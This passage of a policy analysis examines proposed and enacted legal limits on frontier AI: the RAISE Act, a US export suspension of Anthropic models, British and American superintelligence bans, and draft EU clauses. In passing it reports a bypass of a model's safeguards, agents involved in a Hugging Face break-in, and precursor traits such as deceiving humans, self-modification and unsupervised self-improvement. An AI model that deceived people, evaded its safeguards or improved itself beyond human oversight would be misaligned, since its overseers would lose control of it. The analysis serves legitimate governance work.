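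New York's RAISE Act originally banned some frontier model deployments, but amendments removed the ban. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 said that a large developer "shall not deploy" a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments also cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows SB 53 in requiring developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and sets a 72-hour deadline for the reports.

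"Unreasonable risk" was the contested part of both bans. Supporters considered it an ordinary legal standard, since courts routinely decide whether a manufacturer took unreasonable risks. Developers replied that courts can do this for cars because they have a century of accidents to go by, and that a company could not know whether its model was legal until a jury ruled.

### Washington

The US government made the fastest stop yet using an export control, a kind of law that is normally used to keep weapons technology from foreigners and has nothing to do with AI risk tiers. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government ordered the company to suspend access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the company had to disable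 both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

The letter did not detail the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor security holes. These were already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. The government had lifted the controls by 1 July without explaining them, according to *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026).

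The US took two frontier models away from everyone for over two weeks, without publishing any evidence and without a test written for the purpose. People who want a frontier limit may find this encouraging, because it shows that a government can stop a model within hours. It is also a good argument for a proper test. The order concerned who could use the models, so Anthropic could have gone on training with American staff throughout.

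Bills in Congress would create more deliberate powers. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from deploying a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they took part in a federal testing programme. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting the construction of new AI data centres until Congress passed safeguards. That would slow the growth of compute, but companies could still train any model in their existing data centres.

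Anthropic has written a bill as well. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and The Next Web described it in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

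"Imminent" is a hard standard to meet. Suppose government testers found that a new model doubled a novice's chance of making a dangerous pathogen. The risk would be catastrophic, but nobody could say that an attack was about to happen. A judge might well refuse the order, and the wording would justify the refusal. Still, after what happened in June, it is easy to see why Anthropic would want a judge involved.

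Any of these bills that Congress has not passed will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the new Congress meets, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### A British off switch for data centres

The Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would let a minister order data centres in the country to shut down during an AI emergency, as a last resort. More than ten MPs from several parties support it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, helped to write the amendment.

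The order would apply to a building, so it would cover any model inside, whether on sale, in private use or still in training. No power in the EU Act is as simple. The order would also be blunt, since the same data centre may be handling a hospital's records, and it would be of little use against a model that a company trains in Texas. A minister would probably hesitate to issue one until something had already gone badly wrong.

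### How the powers compare

| Power | Trigger | Earliest point | Who has to show what | Is it a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU withdrawal or recall, Article 93 (in force) | "Necessary and appropriate" | Normally once the model is on sale | The Commission justifies the measure | Yes, on one model at a time |
| EU emergency order (in force) | Urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent infringement | Apparently just before sale | The Commission makes a prima facie case | Yes, temporarily |
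| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | The company finds a risk unacceptable | During development | The company satisfies itself | A pause by promise |
| EU conformity assessment (from December 2027, not for models as such) | No assessment yet | Before sale | The provider shows that it complies | Yes, until the system passes |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Safety duties before training, ban before release | The attorney general proves a violation | Yes, on release |
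| California SB 53 (in force) | The developer breaks its own framework | Whenever the framework says | The attorney general proves a violation | Only if the framework contains one |
| New York RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Before release | The attorney general proves a violation | Yes, on release |
| New York RAISE Act, amended (from January 2027) | Missing or false disclosures | Around release | The state proves a violation | No |
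| US export order (used June 2026) | National security | Any time, but for foreigners' access | The government published no evidence | In effect, for over two weeks |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | No part in the testing programme | Before release | The developer submits to testing | Yes, until it takes part |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Imminent catastrophic risk | When the government can prove it | The government convinces a court | Yes, on one model at a time |
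| British amendment | An AI emergency | Any time, including training | The minister decides that there is an emergency | No, an emergency stop |

Most of the real bans apply at or after release. Of the exceptions, the Code applies during development but depends on the company, SB 1047 never became law, and the British power would apply only in emergencies. A drafter who wants to stop a training run therefore has nothing comparable to Article 93, which already offers a way to get a dangerous model off the European market. For that purpose, better staffing may achieve more than a new clause.

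The burden of proof may matter more than the wording of the trigger. Suppose tests give a clear answer for 90 out of 100 new models and an ambiguous one for the other ten. If the government has to prove danger, as in Anthropic's draft, all ten go on sale. If developers have to prove safety, none of the ten does, including any harmless ones. As models get better at recognising tests, the ambiguous group will probably grow, and so will the difference between the two rules. Developers also hold most of the evidence. Requiring them to prove safety seems the better rule for the few largest models, provided a court can review a refusal quickly. For a small company whose model is nowhere near the frontier, proving safety could cost more than the model is worth.

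## Drafting the ban as a separate law: the British and American superintelligence bills

A legislature can limit frontier development through a separate statute, with its own definitions, offences and inspectors, instead of fitting the limit into a risk-based law. Two drafts from 2026, one British and one American, take this approach. Both would ban artificial superintelligence (ASI), which roughly means AI that outperforms people at most tasks or could overpower human authorities. They would also restrict weaker systems that might lead to ASI, so they would affect frontier developers well before anyone built it.

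The campaign group ControlAI wrote the British draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, with support from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a national ban as a first step towards an international agreement. Alex Sobel, the MP behind the shutdown amendment, introduced a superintelligence bill in Parliament on 8 September, although its wording may differ from ControlAI's draft. More than 70 parliamentarians made the case in a letter, but the government turned them down. MPs were due to debate the bill's principles at its second reading on 13 November. As of early December, there is no public sign that the bill has progressed. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law unless the government makes time for them.

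In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. The full text is public as Senate bill S. 5493. *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Like other pending federal bills, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

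### What the British draft would ban

ControlAI defines an ASI system as an AI system that can seriously damage the UK's security because of its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

This definition does not mention intelligence, so a court would not have to compare a machine with a human mind. It may, however, cover narrower systems than the bill's title suggests. If Locksmith's successor could shut down every British police force's communications for a week, that might well count as serious damage to national security, even if the model were good only at hacking. Its maker could reply that the four authorities are joined by "and", so a system has to be able to defeat all of them.

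Because nobody can safely test whether a model could defeat an army, the draft also regulates three kinds of precursor, which inspectors can look for earlier.

| Precursor | Meaning | What the draft names | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | A measurable input that is essential to developing ASI | Compute | Large suppliers keep a register of their customers |
| Skill | An ability that suggests a system is getting closer to ASI | Hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing high-risk technology | Developers must take precautions against improving it, and improving it on purpose is a crime |
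| Accelerant | A research goal that would make ASI much more likely or feasible | Automated AI research and development | Pursuing it is a crime |

The Home Secretary could add to all three categories by regulation, but Parliament would have to vote on new skills and accelerants. Adding to them this way is far quicker than adding a ban to Article 5, which requires a full EU law.

The draft makes it a crime to intentionally or recklessly develop an ASI system or help bring one about. A person is reckless if there was a substantial risk and they ignored it, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same expertise would not have. If someone's work led to a "material improvement" in a precursor skill, the court presumes that the risk was substantial. Deploying or operating an ASI system is a crime only if done intentionally.

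Someone who acts intentionally cannot defend themselves by showing that the work was meant to do good, followed a voluntary code, or was a sideline to other research. In a recklessness case, the court must consider the developer's precautions, but not those designed to manage a superintelligence after it exists, so a company would get little or no credit for building an excellent containment facility.

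The accelerant clause comes closest to a ban on a line of research. It forbids work aimed at enabling AI systems to carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy". Such research includes choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, generating training data and designing specialised chips. A system has material autonomy if it determines or influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each material stage.

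### Registers, inspections and penalties

Under the compute register, the Home Secretary designates suppliers, giving priority to those with a significant share of the national supply. Each designated supplier records who its customers are, how much compute they get and, as far as it knows, what they want it for. Every supplier, designated or not, must report any suspicion that a customer is using its chips to break the law.

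Inspectors can test a model without letting the company watch. The Home Secretary can suspend an activity if they reasonably believe that someone has broken the law or is likely to, and that continuing could contribute to ASI. They can also issue an emergency direction when a precursor skill is approaching a dangerous level, even if nobody has broken any rule. The direction lasts up to six months, and the Home Secretary can renew it after giving Parliament reasons. Both powers can stop a training run, while it is unclear whether the European Commission can do so under Article 93 of the EU Act. Unlike Sobel's shutdown amendment, both powers would let the Home Secretary stop one project and leave the rest of a data centre running.

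Individuals who develop ASI face up to life in prison. A company faces a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. For a company with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fine is £2 billion, and the court can add about £2.7 million for every day the offence continues. The same penalties apply to automated AI research. After a conviction, the court must also order the relevant model weights, training data, code and hardware to be forfeited, and destroyed unless they are needed as evidence. A company that won an appeal after its model was destroyed could not get the model back.

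The bans also bind the Crown, including ministries and the armed forces. The EU Act excludes military systems, so the British draft is stricter on the developers an ordinary regulator would find hardest to control.

The offences cover only activities in the UK. If a laboratory designs a model in London but trains it in Texas, a prosecutor could still argue that a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in Britain. The bill would not prohibit designing and training a model entirely in Texas, however dangerous the model was to Britain.

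### Whether "material improvement" covers ordinary work

ControlAI's draft defines an improvement in a precursor skill as "material" if an expert in evaluating AI would consider it a meaningful increase. This definition applies only to the section on precautions, and the sections that create the most serious offences use the same phrase without defining it. A court would probably borrow the definition, but someone facing life in prison could reasonably object that the law should have been clearer.

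The definition also contains no number. Suppose Locksmith breaks into 40 of 100 simulated networks, and an updated version breaks into 48 of another 100. One expert might call that difference meaningful, while another could point out that two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about one time in four by chance. The Home Secretary may set test methods and thresholds, but a court can treat them only as evidence and may reach a different conclusion.

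Even with a perfect measurement, several kinds of ordinary work could be illegal:

- Locksmith's maker improves the tool's hacking skills so that banks can test their defences better. This is a deliberate improvement in a precursor skill, and the benefit to banks is no defence. Keeping an engineer in charge doesn't help either, if the tool could work without one.
- A software company trains a coding assistant on more code and later finds that it has also become better at hacking. The improvement was accidental, but the law presumes that the risk was substantial. The case then depends on what the company knew and what precautions it took.
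- A start-up makes an AI agent better at running an online shop. The financial skill covers any agent that can independently earn enough to acquire services or other resources, with no minimum sum. Renting a small server costs a few pounds a month, so most agents that can sell things would qualify.

The third result is probably unintended, and a minimum sum would mostly prevent it. The first is harder to fix, because a law that treats independent hacking as a step towards superintelligence will also treat better defensive testing as one. ControlAI might reasonably accept that consequence, but then a clear exception or a licence for security companies would be fairer than leaving them at risk of prosecution.

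The precautions could extend to coding assistants. The regulations must deal with abilities that are likely to improve a precursor skill, even if they are not precursor skills themselves. Programming is such an ability, so a minister would have to regulate how companies train almost every general-purpose model. But the draft requires the burden to be proportionate to the risk, and the minister must publish the reasoning and review it at least every six months.

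The ban on automated research may be both too broad and too easy to evade. A graduate student who lets an AI agent choose the settings for 200 small training runs overnight may be committing a crime, because nobody approved each choice in advance. A frontier laboratory could have an employee approve every stage with a click and argue that its research was no longer autonomous. Under the draft's rules on precursor skills, human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory" does not count. The draft has no equivalent rule for automated research, and a drafter who copied the ban should add one.

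A numbering mistake would also weaken the precautions. The draft sets a fine for an offence under section 13(7), which covers the minister's own reviews, but the offence of ignoring the precautions is in section 13(9). Parliament would probably correct this before passing the bill.

### What the American bill would ban and pause

The American bill has two definitions of superintelligence, and the first became narrower between the bill's announcement and its introduction. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The introduced text covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan,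 2026).

The second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This resembles ControlAI's test but is harder to meet, because a system could badly damage one country's security without being able to overpower humanity. The September summary had given overthrowing or undermining the US government as an example of disempowerment.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also ban systems that show any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even for internal use. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is getting around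 restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

Separately, the bill would pause work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. Stan reports that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

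This would pause development, since training runs above the threshold would have to stop. But the condition for ending the pause concerns the regulator and has little to do with whether AI has become safer. A president who opposed the law could staff the department quickly and approve weak rules, while one who liked the pause could extend it indefinitely by leaving a few posts empty. A deadline for the department could prevent an indefinite extension. Weak rules are harder to prevent, but the law could require a specific result, such as an independently tested method of containment, before the pause ends.

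Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The September summary compares this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also says that companies would be subject to the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

### Whether the American bill would ban models already on sale

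The first definition, as Stan reports it, does not specify which people a model has to beat or who chooses the tasks. Suppose an agency draws up 100 mental tasks, from drafting contracts to solving equations, and a model outperforms an ordinary adult on 80 of them, a professional on 45 and the world's leading expert on 10. If the standard is an ordinary adult, the model is an illegal superintelligence. If the standard is a professional, the model is legal, although 45 tasks might have counted as the "broad range" in the September summary.

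A court might therefore find that some models on sale in 2026 meet the definition, especially if most of the tasks the agency chose involved writing, mathematics or code. The same models might fall well short if the list included many tasks that depend on experience of a particular workplace or family.

The precursor clause is much more likely to cover existing models. Reason points out that the sponsors' press release for the introduced bill describes today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". The clause lists both abilities, so the bill would ban these models if the sponsors' description is accurate.

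The sponsors could reply that automating some research tasks is different from automating "the process" of AI research, which might mean all of it. But the same trait also covers greatly accelerating that process, and METR estimates that AI accounts for most of the recent doubling of Anthropic's pace. The company's lawyers could dispute that twice as fast is "greatly" faster, but the company would be taking a large risk if losing that argument could send its executives to prison.

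Deception is an even easier trait to find, since a poker program that bluffs can deceive a human. Read literally, the clause would ban that program however little compute it was trained with. Casar presumably does not want this, since he said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hoped for medical breakthroughs. A court would probably read "deceive humans" in light of the bill's purpose and require more serious deception.

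The word "possess" is also a problem, because anyone who has downloaded an open-source model possesses it. If the model showed a listed trait, thousands of students and small companies could be breaking the law without having trained anything. Some would not know what the model could do, though the requirement of intent or recklessness should protect many of them from criminal charges.

The September summary suggests a milder approach, in which the new agency would supervise the "removal of dangerous capabilities". Under such a rule, a company could repair its model instead of withdrawing it. Removal is hard to verify, though, because a model may stop showing an ability in tests and still have it. Stan also reports that an official summary lists self-modification as a warning sign, a much weaker role than Reason and Roll Call describe. Legislators would need to decide which they wanted, because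 a crime that carries 20 years in prison must be defined more narrowly than a warning sign.

### Stopping data centres instead

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders proposed in the U.S. Senate in March, would ban an input to AI development by halting data centre construction. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, and there is no public sign of a vote on it.

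This bill avoids the difficult definitions in the other two, because an inspector can see whether someone is building a data centre without testing a model or deciding what intelligence is. It also has support from unlikely allies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, have both campaigned against data centres.

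But a company could keep training in the buildings it already has. An existing data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would complete a run of 10^25 operations in about 29 days. The moratorium would not stop that run, but the superintelligence bill's pause would.

A moratorium on data-centre construction would mainly affect future growth, because companies would have to take chips from customers or other research for larger training runs. Unless the law exempted them, it would also stop data centres unrelated to frontier models, including those for hospitals. It would therefore slow the whole industry fairly well, but it would be a poor way to stop a particular model.

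### The arguments for and against

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), the sponsors argue that companies are already losing control of their models. They cite the Hugging Face break-in and point out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done. Casar adds that advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck.

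The press release also cites the companies' own promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" of a technology it could not operate safely, OpenAI had said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. The sponsors say the bill would hold companies to their word, and Casar told reporters that no other industry sets limits according to its own appetite for risk. These promises are good support for a mandatory pause but weaker support for a permanent ban, because each company meant to resume once its safeguards had caught up.

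Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Fortune. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and objected to taking the gamble. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, expected the current path to end in catastrophe. Neither statement is about the bill's wording.

Some critics accept much of the sponsors' case. The AI researcher Gary Marcus has long called for a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposes a permanent ban by one country alone. He was responding to the September summary, but the ban in the introduced bill is still permanent. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but called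 for a more measured approach.

Reason objects on principle to banning systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That objection would rule out any capability ban. But the principle already has exceptions, since the law forbids possessing some dangerous things, such as nerve agents, before anyone gets hurt. The magazine has a stronger objection to the vague precursor clause, because it is much easier to avoid making nerve gas than to avoid making a model with a trait that "could lead to" something nobody has built.

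The other main objection is that rivals would carry on developing superintelligence. The day before the bill's introduction, President Trump said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that America was leading China "by a lot". If he is right about the lead, a short pause would be less risky for the United States than critics suggest, but under a permanent ban any lead would eventually run out. Both drafts address the objection by requiring the government to seek an international ban, but neither makes the national ban depend on getting one. Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement.

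The objection is stronger against the British draft, because Britain could stop every training run on its territory and still face models trained in America or China. ControlAI would answer that some country has to go first. Britain would gain some credibility in negotiations if it had already accepted the limits it wanted others to adopt, though it is hard to know whether the American or Chinese government would care.

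Casar may now prefer a smaller bill. Reason reports that in an interview released on 11 November he called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thought it might attract some Republicans. The existing bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it, so it would be a poor source for the wording. ControlAI's accelerant clause is more detailed and would be a better starting point, with a stricter rule on human approval.

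Other members of Congress want to block dangerous models without banning superintelligence outright. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. MONITOR would require approval before every release of an advanced model. None would override stronger state laws. These bills don't need to define superintelligence in advance, but release approval comes after training and perhaps after months of internal use.

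### What the bills contain that Article 5 lacks

| Part of the law | British draft | American bill | Article 5 of the EU Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts | Developing, helping to develop, deploying or operating | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying, including in-house | Supplying or using |
| Earlier trigger | Precursor skills | Precursor traits, and 10^25 operations for the pause | None for frontier models |
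| Control of compute | Suppliers register their customers | No work above the threshold during the pause | None |
| Automated AI research | A crime | A ban on systems able to automate or greatly accelerate it | Outside the ban during development |
| Who can update the details | The Home Secretary | A new department | Parliament and the Council, through a full law |
| Maximum penalty | Life in prison, or 10% of turnover for companies | 20 years in prison, or dissolution for companies | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
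| What happens to the model | Destruction after a conviction | The agency supervises the destruction of ASI | No specific rule |

The core prohibition in either bill is short enough to fit in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. If legislators also amended the research exclusions, they could write that nobody may develop an AI system able to overpower the public authorities of a member state. The bills' other provisions would not fit there. A register of chip customers is a continuing duty on companies that may never build an AI system, and a charter is a form of permission. The EU could put both elsewhere in the Act, perhaps beside the duties for general-purpose models. Prison sentences would probably need a separate EU directive, because the EU's power over criminal law comes from a different treaty provision.

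Britain's Parliament has the legal authority to ban an activity simply because it considers it dangerous, so ControlAI did not have to connect a training run with trade between countries. EU institutions would face the same limits on their powers whether they put the ban in Article 5 or in a separate regulation.

Article 5 already comes with national authorities, a complaints procedure, fines and several years of guidance. The American bill would have to create a cabinet department before its pause could end. The British draft would take effect three months after becoming law, but its rules on skills and research would have little effect until the Home Secretary issued the necessary regulations. A government that had opposed the bill could delay them, because the draft sets no deadline for most of them.

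## Testing three sample clauses for a frontier limit

Article 5 could include a ban on superintelligence or more modest limits on frontier models. The three clauses below are illustrations, and no legislature has proposed them. Each would join the list in Article 5(1), which begins "The following AI practices shall be prohibited".

- Clause A: "the placing on the market or the putting into service of a general-purpose AI system whose capabilities make the death of 100 or more people a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, where the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it"
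- Clause B: "the training of a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations"
- Clause C: "for 12 months after this point begins to apply, the training, the placing on the market or the putting into service of a general-purpose AI model more capable than every model on the Union market on the first day of that period"

| Question | Clause A | Clause B | Clause C |
|---|---|---|---|
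| Can anyone measure the object in time? | Partly, by testing before release | Yes, from the training plan | Not reliably until training ends |
| Does the ban cover the activity? | Yes for systems, no for bare model weights | Probably not, because of the research exclusions | Release yes, training probably not |
| Does the EU have the authority? | Probably | Doubtful | Probably for release, doubtful for training |
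| Can an authority see a breach? | Usually, once the system is on sale | Only with records of chip use or a tip from staff | Release yes, training only from inside the company |
| What would the fine do? | Deter most sellers with a large turnover | Little to a laboratory with no sales | Little if a head start is worth more |
| How does it end? | Model by model, when safeguards are good enough | It doesn't | After 12 months |

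### Clause A: a ban on dangerous releases

Clause A uses the foreseeable-output test from the European Union's deepfake ban, but the word "reproducible" is hard to apply here. An inspector can check whether a photo-editing tool will produce a fake nude twice, but nobody can run the same check on 100 deaths, so a company could argue that the clause never applies.

An inspector can safely reproduce the system's output, such as usable instructions for growing a pathogen or a successful attack on a copy of a hospital's network. A better version of the clause would ban a system "whose capabilities make carrying out, or substantially helping with, an act capable of killing 100 or more people a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". New York's original RAISE Act used the same figure but counted serious injuries as well as deaths.

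Suppose testers let the Lyon company's model attack the copied network 20 times, and it shuts down the intensive care monitors 17 times. The output is clearly reproducible. The company could still argue that nurses would notice and that far fewer than 100 patients would die, so the authority would need evidence from doctors as well as hackers.

The safeguards standard also needs changing. Under the deepfake ban, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of forbidden material. If 1,000 people a year seriously tried to get help with a biological weapon and the safeguards stopped 99.9% of them, one would still get it. That risk could be unacceptable even if the company had the best filters in the industry. Clause A could instead require that the system not make an attacker appreciably more likely to succeed.

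The word "system" leaves another gap, because a developer who publishes only a model's weights has not supplied a system. Whoever adds an interface becomes the system's provider, and that person may be an anonymous volunteer. Writing "system or model" would close the gap.

Anthropic's chief executive wants governments to have a similar power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law that would let the government block releases, and even training, that present an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) agrees that governments should have this power, but thinks the state of risk assessment makes contested judgement calls unavoidable. He would rather limit the computing power that companies use for research than block models case by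 case.

If judgement calls are unavoidable, the drafter has to decide who loses when the evidence is unclear. Requiring the provider to prove that its safeguards work would make sense. But recital 15 in the Council of the EU's text of the Digital Omnibus acknowledges that penalties for breaking the deepfake bans may be criminal in nature, and a company facing a fine in the billions could invoke the presumption of innocence. The drafter could reduce this problem by banning release without prior clearance. The company would have to demonstrate safety to get clearance, while the authority would only have to prove that the company had released the model without it.

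Clause A is the best of the three for Article 5. With the output test, the words "or model" and a clearance rule, it would need no change to Article 2 and no generous reading of the EU's powers. Unlike Article 93, it would stop a release without the Commission having to act first. It may also have the best political prospects. The British government will not back a superintelligence ban but is exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

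### Clause B: a ban on large training runs

Of the three clauses, Clause B restricts what is easiest to measure. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, a run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 chips about 29 days. That many chips draw more than 100 megawatts, and a company has to plan their use well ahead, so an inspector could examine the plan before training began.

The word "training" still needs a definition. A company could take a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and train it further with another 2 × 10^25 in a separate project. Neither project would exceed the limit, but the total for the finished model would be 1.1 × 10^26. The clause should count all the operations used to train a model, including those used to train any model it started from.

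As written, Clause B would probably have no effect, because the Act excludes development before release. Adding the sentence "Article 2(6) and (8) do not apply to this point" would fix this. Without it, supporters could argue that legislators do not intend to pass a meaningless clause, and a court might agree, but it would be careless to rely on that. Even with the added sentence, the EU's power to ban training would remain doubtful, and an amendment to the Act cannot settle that.

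The EU already has some ways to learn about large runs. Providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. That duty may not bind a company that keeps its model private, so an inspector would need other evidence.

ControlAI's British draft has two tools that could help detect a breach of Clause B. Designated chip suppliers would regularly report their total capacity and the share that goes to each of their largest customers. The Home Secretary would have six months to set up protection for whistleblowers, with anonymous channels and immunity for people who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent a breach. A training run big enough to break Clause B needs many engineers, and one of them may be a better source than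 the supplier's records.

The more serious objection is that Clause B would stop the wrong models. It would ban a mediocre chatbot that an inefficient developer trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and allow the Lyon company's model, which can break into hospitals but took only 3 × 10^25. It would also allow most of the Claude models released in 2026, which Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes a METR researcher who considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute alone.

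Clause B should therefore not go into Article 5 as an outright ban. The smallest useful change would be to add "without authorisation" after "training" and to include the sentence about Article 2. The compute limit would then determine only which runs need a permit, and the developer of the inefficient chatbot could get one.

### Clause C: a pause on more capable models

The difficult phrase in Clause C is "more capable". On Epoch AI's index, a successor might have to score several points higher before anyone could be sure it was better. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

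A company might also not discover that it had broken the law until it tested the finished model. With a limit on pretraining loss, it would find out earlier. Larsen and colleagues think a ban, for at least the next few months, on training models with lower perplexity would be good, but less good than other ways of slowing progress. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries such a limit would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

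Clause C would also affect companies unequally. If the best model on the market scored 160 when the pause began, its maker would have to stop, while a rival at 150 could keep training until it reached 160. Some people would welcome the extra competition, but the leading company would have good reason to challenge the clause in court.

Unless legislators also amended Article 2, the clause would pause little besides releases. The leading company could train throughout the 12 months, then release everything it had built the day after the pause ended.

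Even a pause that covered training might delay dangerous capabilities only slightly if other research continued. Lifland's modelling suggests that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks would postpone them by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Clause C should cause a longer delay because it lasts longer and also covers later stages of training, but companies could still stockpile better algorithms.

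Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. Kaplan also wants pacing to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight.

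According to Lifland's modelling, a waiting period would delay AI much more than a brief halt to pretraining:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, which Anthropic has promised to try | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

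These are medians with wide uncertainty. They also assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout. The longer waiting period would have to start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Still, the comparison suggests that a drafter should focus more on what companies do with a new model than on when they finish training it.

A waiting period would also fit Article 5 better, because it would ban a use. A replacement for Clause C might read: "for 90 days after its training ends, the use of a general-purpose AI model significantly more capable than its provider's earlier models in order to develop another such model". The clause would need a sentence confirming that use inside the company counts, even for research and development. Training could stay outside the Act. The words "significantly more capable" would remain hard to apply, but a mistake would delay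 the company by only 90 days.

Inspectors would have to know what happens inside the laboratory. Amodei wants the law to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. The job logs that Larsen and Dean propose could also verify a waiting period. Larsen and Dean hope for an error of about 6%, but that could still hide several large training runs. A company with 100,000 chips can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. Concealing 6% of that would give it about 7.6 × 10^25 operations, enough for seven training runs above the Act's threshold for systemic risk.

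The original Clause C could work as a short pause on releases. As a pause on training, it would need the same exception to Article 2 as Clause B and a measure that works before training ends. Even then, its legal authority would be uncertain. Replacing it with the waiting period would require less legal change and probably achieve more.

### How a pause ends

A pause can end on a fixed date, continue only if legislators vote to renew it, or last until someone meets a condition. The choice matters most when nobody acts, because development then resumes under the first two designs but stays paused under the third.

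A fixed end date is the easiest to defend as proportionate, because companies know how long they will have to wait. But companies can wait out the 12 months, and the limit may end without any progress on safety.

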